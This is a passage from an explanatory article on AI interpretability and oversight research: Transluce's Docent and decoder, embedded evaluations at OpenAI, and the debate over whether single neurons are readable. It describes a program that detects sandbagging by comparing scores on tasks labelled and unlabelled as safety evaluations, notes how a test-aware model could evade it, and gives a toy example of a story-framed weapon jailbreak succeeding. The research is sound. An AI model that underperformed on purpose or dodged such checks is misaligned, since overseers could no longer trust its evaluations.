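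This is a useful check, and an ordinary activation oracle provides no such list. But the same description also includes full stops and references to future events, so the concept may well be active for many harmless requests. Even if Llama represents legal liability, it may refuse for some other reason, and Huang and colleagues accept that the reason is hard to test directly.

The researchers had better evidence about an arithmetic mistake. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and times and dates came up in about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. In earlier work, Transluce had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates. This supports the decoder's answer much more strongly than the matching descriptions do, because changing the suspected cause also changed the behaviour.

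### Docent and the agents that ran out of time

Trust is less of a problem with Docent, because users can often check its explanations by counting. A user describes a concern in ordinary language, and language models search transcripts of agents' work for relevant cases.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents carry out complex tasks on a computer's command line. The newer model scored 36.9% on the official leaderboard, compared with 43.4% for the older one. When Transluce ran the benchmark itself, the newer model trailed by 11.4 percentage points.

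To find out why, Transluce took tasks that one model had failed and the other had completed. A language model compared the two transcripts in each of more than 100 pairs of runs and wrote a short explanation of the failure. Transluce then used Docent to look for patterns across the explanations. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file, while GPT-5.1 Codex tended to start something slow, such as a large software installation, and run out of time. The benchmark's instructions did not mention a time limit.

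This account came from a language model, so Transluce checked it against the data. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. On tasks where neither timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points. Transluce concluded that timeouts were probably the cause. The whole analysis took less than an hour.

The 49% and 29% are simple counts, so readers can accept them without trusting Docent. The 7-point lead is harder to interpret because excluding tasks on which a model ran out of time probably leaves mostly quick ones. GPT-5.1 Codex might not have the same advantage on slow tasks, even with unlimited time. Rerunning the benchmark with a longer time limit would show whether it does.

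None of this required access to the models' internals, so an outsider can do the same for closed models. A transcript is enough to answer many practical questions, such as whether a benchmark measures skill or speed. But Docent can't find a motive that doesn't show in what the agent writes or does.

### Turning questions into experiments

Transluce hopes eventually to back an assistant's answers with programs that people can run, a plan it set out in *Foundation Models for Oversight* in July 2026. The paper's main example is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A short program generates 20 tasks of a given type and gives each to a model twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another language model marks the replies out of ten. If the average mark is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program counts this as sandbagging.

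Transluce would train an oversight model on the records of a huge number of such experiments. The oversight model would learn to predict some of a program's outputs from the code and the other outputs. It could also work backwards, from a result to the kind of task that would produce it:

P(task type | gap > 1.5) ∝ P(gap > 1.5 | task type) × P(task type)

Suppose that 20% of the task types in the training data involve coding and 80% involve essays, and that the gap appears for 30% of the coding types and 5% of the essay types. The gap then appears for coding types that make up 6% of all task types and essay types that make up 4%, so 60% of the oversight model's suggestions should involve coding. A different mix of tasks would change that percentage, and Transluce acknowledges that an unnatural mix could lead to poor inferences.

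Under the proposal, an AI assistant would write about 100,000 programs based on experiments in machine-learning papers, and each would run on about 10,000 inputs. This would produce about a trillion tokens of training data, roughly 10,000 times the amount at which the decoder's concepts levelled off. Even if the assistant misread a paper, the program would still accurately record the experiment it ran. Further training would teach the oversight model to search for rare behaviours and to turn plain-English questions into code.

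So far this is mostly a plan, but Transluce has said in advance what should happen at each stage. For example, a model trained on about 100 kinds of task and then specialised in one should do better at that task than a model trained only on it. If it doesn't, there will be little reason to build a general oversight model. By November 2026 Transluce had published studies of scaling laws for two narrower tasks: making a model produce an exact string and predicting the effects of fine-tuning.

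The plan answers the objection about opaque explainers better than the decoder does, because users could check any testable claim themselves instead of trusting the assistant. But running the code does not show that it measures the right thing. A model that can recognise a test without the label might do equally badly both times, and the program would miss the sandbagging. The language model that assigns the marks may also be wrong. Transluce plans to have people rate how well the programs capture the original questions, so the method would still depend on human judgement, though flaws are much easier to find in a short program than in a neural network.

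### Inside OpenAI

The embedded assessments at OpenAI, in which outside researchers work inside the company, give Transluce and Goodfire a chance to apply their methods to models that outsiders can't normally study.

Goodfire will use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. For its public review of the alignment evaluations, Transluce will have six weeks' access, from early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It will also get the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The published list of what Transluce will get doesn't include activations, so tools like Docent will probably be more useful for this review than a decoder. Transluce should therefore see less of how the models work than Goodfire does, but it will be freer to tell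 the public what it finds.

OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse its requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than any redactions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before outsiders usually test a model. If Transluce found something similar in an internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

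The access also falls well short of what Altman promised in September, when he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four outside groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Interviews seem especially relevant to Transluce's task, since the people who built a test often know best what it fails to catch.

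Apollo Research, another of the four groups, has more time. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But Mowshowitz reported that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. He was glad that OpenAI had started the programme without being forced to, and thought the four groups were good choices, but he also thought the programme clearly didn't meet Altman's commitment.

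OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. But it did have proposals to work from, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs. The forum released a standard for outside evaluations in December 2025, and more than 200 people signed its September 2026 open letter on minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. Transluce will use the 2025 standard to document the conditions of its own assessment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not yet agreed on the details.

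## The dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and Transluce's decoder all use a second trained network to interpret the model. Researchers accepted this because most believed that a model's own neurons were too tangled to read. Transluce published evidence against that belief in November 2025, and Goodfire went much further a year later. If they are right, researchers could study a model's own parts without first training another network.

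### Transluce's neuron circuits

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for circuits made of single neurons, instead of learned features, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Transluce had released a first version in November 2025. The main task was subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

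The researchers gave each neuron a score for its contribution to the preference:

s = (a − a′) × g

Here a is the neuron's activation on the original sentence, a′ is its activation when the subject changes from plural to singular or the reverse, and g is the rate at which the preference changes with the activation. A neuron with a = 3, a′ = 1 and g = 0.2 scores 0.4. The researchers ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest scorers and set all the others to their average activations. They then used 40 new pairs to measure how much of the preference survived:

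faithfulness = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

In this formula, m is the strength of the preference in the full model, m_C is its strength with only the circuit intact, and m₀ is its strength with every neuron set to its average. If m is 4, m₀ is 0 and m_C is 3.8, the circuit accounts for 95% of the preference. The researchers also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, and checked that the preference disappeared.

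About 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller or more faithful. Autoencoders had done better in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons measured each layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating g closed the remaining gap. Neurons also have the advantage of being actual parts of the model, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction errors add a term to a circuit that nobody can interpret.

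The researchers also tried a harder task than choosing between two forms of a verb. They asked the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their software found a circuit of 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that Anthropic had found in a different model using learned features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capital of some other state. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

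These interventions are good evidence that the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. But steering the group labelled "state" did not change the model's top answer, and the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cammarata's essay

At OpenAI, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That neuron became the most famous polysemantic neuron, and superposition became the leading explanation for neurons like it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata now argues that researchers, himself included, misread this evidence. He calls the essay a "working hypothesis".

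He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and cars share. He also reinterprets a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but he now says no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for such storage.

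New experiments support him. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with more modern architectural features, without changing its size or training data. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would suggest that with less room they would pack more unrelated things into each neuron. This is strong evidence about one family of image models, but much weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more.

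Cammarata's main idea about language models is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron branches out during training from one pattern to related ones, and then from those to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions, but its training history shows how they are connected.

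Cammarata and his colleagues also roughly audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They estimate that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

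The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, the tools and the unit being counted have all changed. Counting poles instead of neurons makes the same network look easier to read, as with neuron 2 in the toy layer.

The audit's result also depends on where researchers set their thresholds. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and whether these responses belong to a single concept is a matter of judgement. Cammarata warns readers not to rely too heavily on the numbers, and says he included them because early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without them. A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as "related". Almost any two ideas can be linked in enough small steps, so a patient researcher could find an explanation for many neurons. A stricter test is whether a description predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs.

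### The companion paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran tests of this kind. The team included Cammarata and McGrath, and it studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in each layer. The researchers kept the 320 most active and set the rest to zero:

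320 / 4,096 ≈ 7.8%

Removing the other 92.2% raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would have risen to about 2.06, and the probability the model typically gives the correct next token would have fallen from about 13.5% to 12.8%. Weak activations are the hardest to interpret, so the small effect of removing them helps Goodfire's case.

But the loss is an average, and it would rise by the same amount if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the model gave the correct answer on the other 1% a probability about 330 times lower. This might not matter for a model that writes advertising copy, but someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour might care only about that 1%.

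Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers call some neurons "genuinely polysemantic". AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because even a vague description of a neuron for Colorado would rule out most random text. In a harder test, new passages written with the help of the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

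Support also comes from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automatic description of what activates this neuron, produced with Transluce's method, doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Some neurons that look polysemantic may therefore have a single function that researchers missed because they looked only at the inputs.

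### Larger models need more neurons

The 7.8% figure comes from one model. In late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the team measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Within each of the four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold (36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20). The other families showed the same pattern:

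| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The rises differ partly because the families cover different size ranges. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with four times for Granite.

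Describing every neuron that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take nearly three million words, at ten words per neuron. This doesn't contradict Transluce's result, because 200 neurons were enough only for one choice between two verb forms, whereas the new test required preserving almost all of the model's predictions. Researchers may still find a small circuit for a narrow question, but a complete account of what a model is doing takes more work as the model grows, even if each neuron is perfectly clear.

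The inneratom-ai team also questions the 7.8% figure. It excludes a *shared expert*, a block of neurons that processes every token, which the Goodfire researchers left untouched. With those neurons included, Goodfire's method kept about 18% of the active neurons. When the inneratom-ai team ranked all the active neurons together, they had to keep 12% for the model to stay within the same limit. That is still a small share, so the correction weakens Goodfire's finding but does not overturn it.

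A more serious possibility is that the router makes the neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only text about geography, even an unselective neuron in that expert will look like a geography neuron. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when the team sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The team has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Its tests also measure how many neurons matter, not whether people can understand them. It plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

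### The critics

Some researchers greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic advance, while others thought it changed very little. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several objections that MIT Technology Review gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Potts isn't hostile to interpretability or to the study of neurons. He commented on an earlier draft of Transluce's paper, and in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he discussed the scepticism and dismissal that the field's researchers often face.

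"Hunch" was a fair description of much of the evidence on language models in October, and it was close to Cammarata's own label. It is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published their tests. The other half of Potts's objection still stands, because a researcher who can read each neuron must also work out what the neurons do together.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI safe, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He also thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Cammarata is counting neuron poles with one main job, while Hilton is presumably judging how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Someone could know the main job of nearly every neuron pole and still understand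 little about how they work together.

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. His reaction fits his doubt that researchers can understand enough of a model to rule out deception. In a model with a million neuron poles, the 2–4% that Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles. Transluce needed only 200 neurons to account for a grammatical rule. Deception is surely more complicated than grammar, but 20,000 poles could easily be enough to produce it.

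Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far and that the news is not a full solution. He still hopes it will encourage AI safety researchers, who don't often hear good news.

Another objection concerns the text on which Goodfire tests its neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability partly to predict how models will behave in unfamiliar situations. Ordinary text may never trigger the behaviour that matters, so the post suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and random patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. It also proposes that an explanation should tell researchers more than they would learn by reading the prompt, a standard that activation oracles often fail to meet.

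If a neuron also responds to something that appears once in every 100 billion tokens, a sample of 10 billion has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Goodfire's agents can partly get around this by writing their own text, but they are likely to write the kind of text that the neuron's description already suggests. Tigges and colleagues did find a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado", so their methods can find some rare modes, though nobody knows how many they miss.

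### From neurons to decisions

Linda Linsefors agrees with Goodfire about the neurons but not about the rest of the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition occurs mainly in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, every layer has 14,336 neurons, but the stream has only 4,096 numbers at each token, so the need to compress information is much greater there. Superposition among the neurons as well would create too much noise, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile for a network.

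Some of the evidence comes from Goodfire's own work on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler parts. If the neurons carried out more separate computations than there are neurons, the method should find more parts in use than neurons. Goodfire's version, VPD, found fewer. This supports Cammarata's view of superposition, provided that VPD isn't missing many parts. It may also mean that some of the model's natural units are groups of neurons, in which case describing neurons one at a time would split those units up.

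Superposition in the stream would matter because neurons in different layers communicate through it. The toy example shows why. This time, let the patterns for dogs, rain and French be what three clearly readable neurons write into a stream of two numbers. A neuron in a later layer detects dogs by measuring activity along the dog pattern, (1, 0). Its connection to the dog neuron has strength 1. But the rain pattern is (−0.5, 0.87), so its connection to the rain neuron has strength

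(−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5

The negative connection between rain and dogs exists only because three patterns have to share two numbers. The network never learned that rain suppresses dogs, though anyone reading the connections would conclude that it had. On a text about rain alone, the connection has no effect, because the later neuron receives −0.5 and ReLU turns that into zero. It does harm on a text about both rain and dogs, where it reduces the signal for dogs from 1 to 0.5.

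In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied such useless or harmful connections, which they call "interference weights", in a model with a single layer. In the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they joined were never active together. A researcher could therefore understand every part of a model and still be misled by the connections between the parts.

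Even without interference, a list of readable neurons can leave a decision unexplained. Imagine a model with one neuron, h, that detects harmful requests and another, s, that detects stories. The model refuses a request whenever

h − ws > 0.5

When a user asks for instructions for making a weapon as part of a story, h and s are both 1. If w is 0.2, the left side is 0.8 and the model refuses. If w is 0.8, the left side is 0.2 and the model complies. The neurons have the same descriptions and activations in both cases, so only the connection determines whether the jailbreak works.

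When Arora and colleagues also traced the links between neurons in the grammar task, they needed about 100,000 links to exceed 80% faithfulness. But the essay *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, about models trained to have few connections, warns that researchers who look only for the smallest circuit that performs a task may get a misleading explanation of how the model does it.

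Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Transluce's Dallas experiment suggests one way to find out. The descriptions alone could not show whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. When the Texas neurons were suppressed, the model gave another state's capital, which was evidence that the state was a step in the answer. Arora and colleagues have since automated much of the tracing and describing of circuits, which should make such experiments easier to run, though a safety researcher would still have to know which decisions to test.
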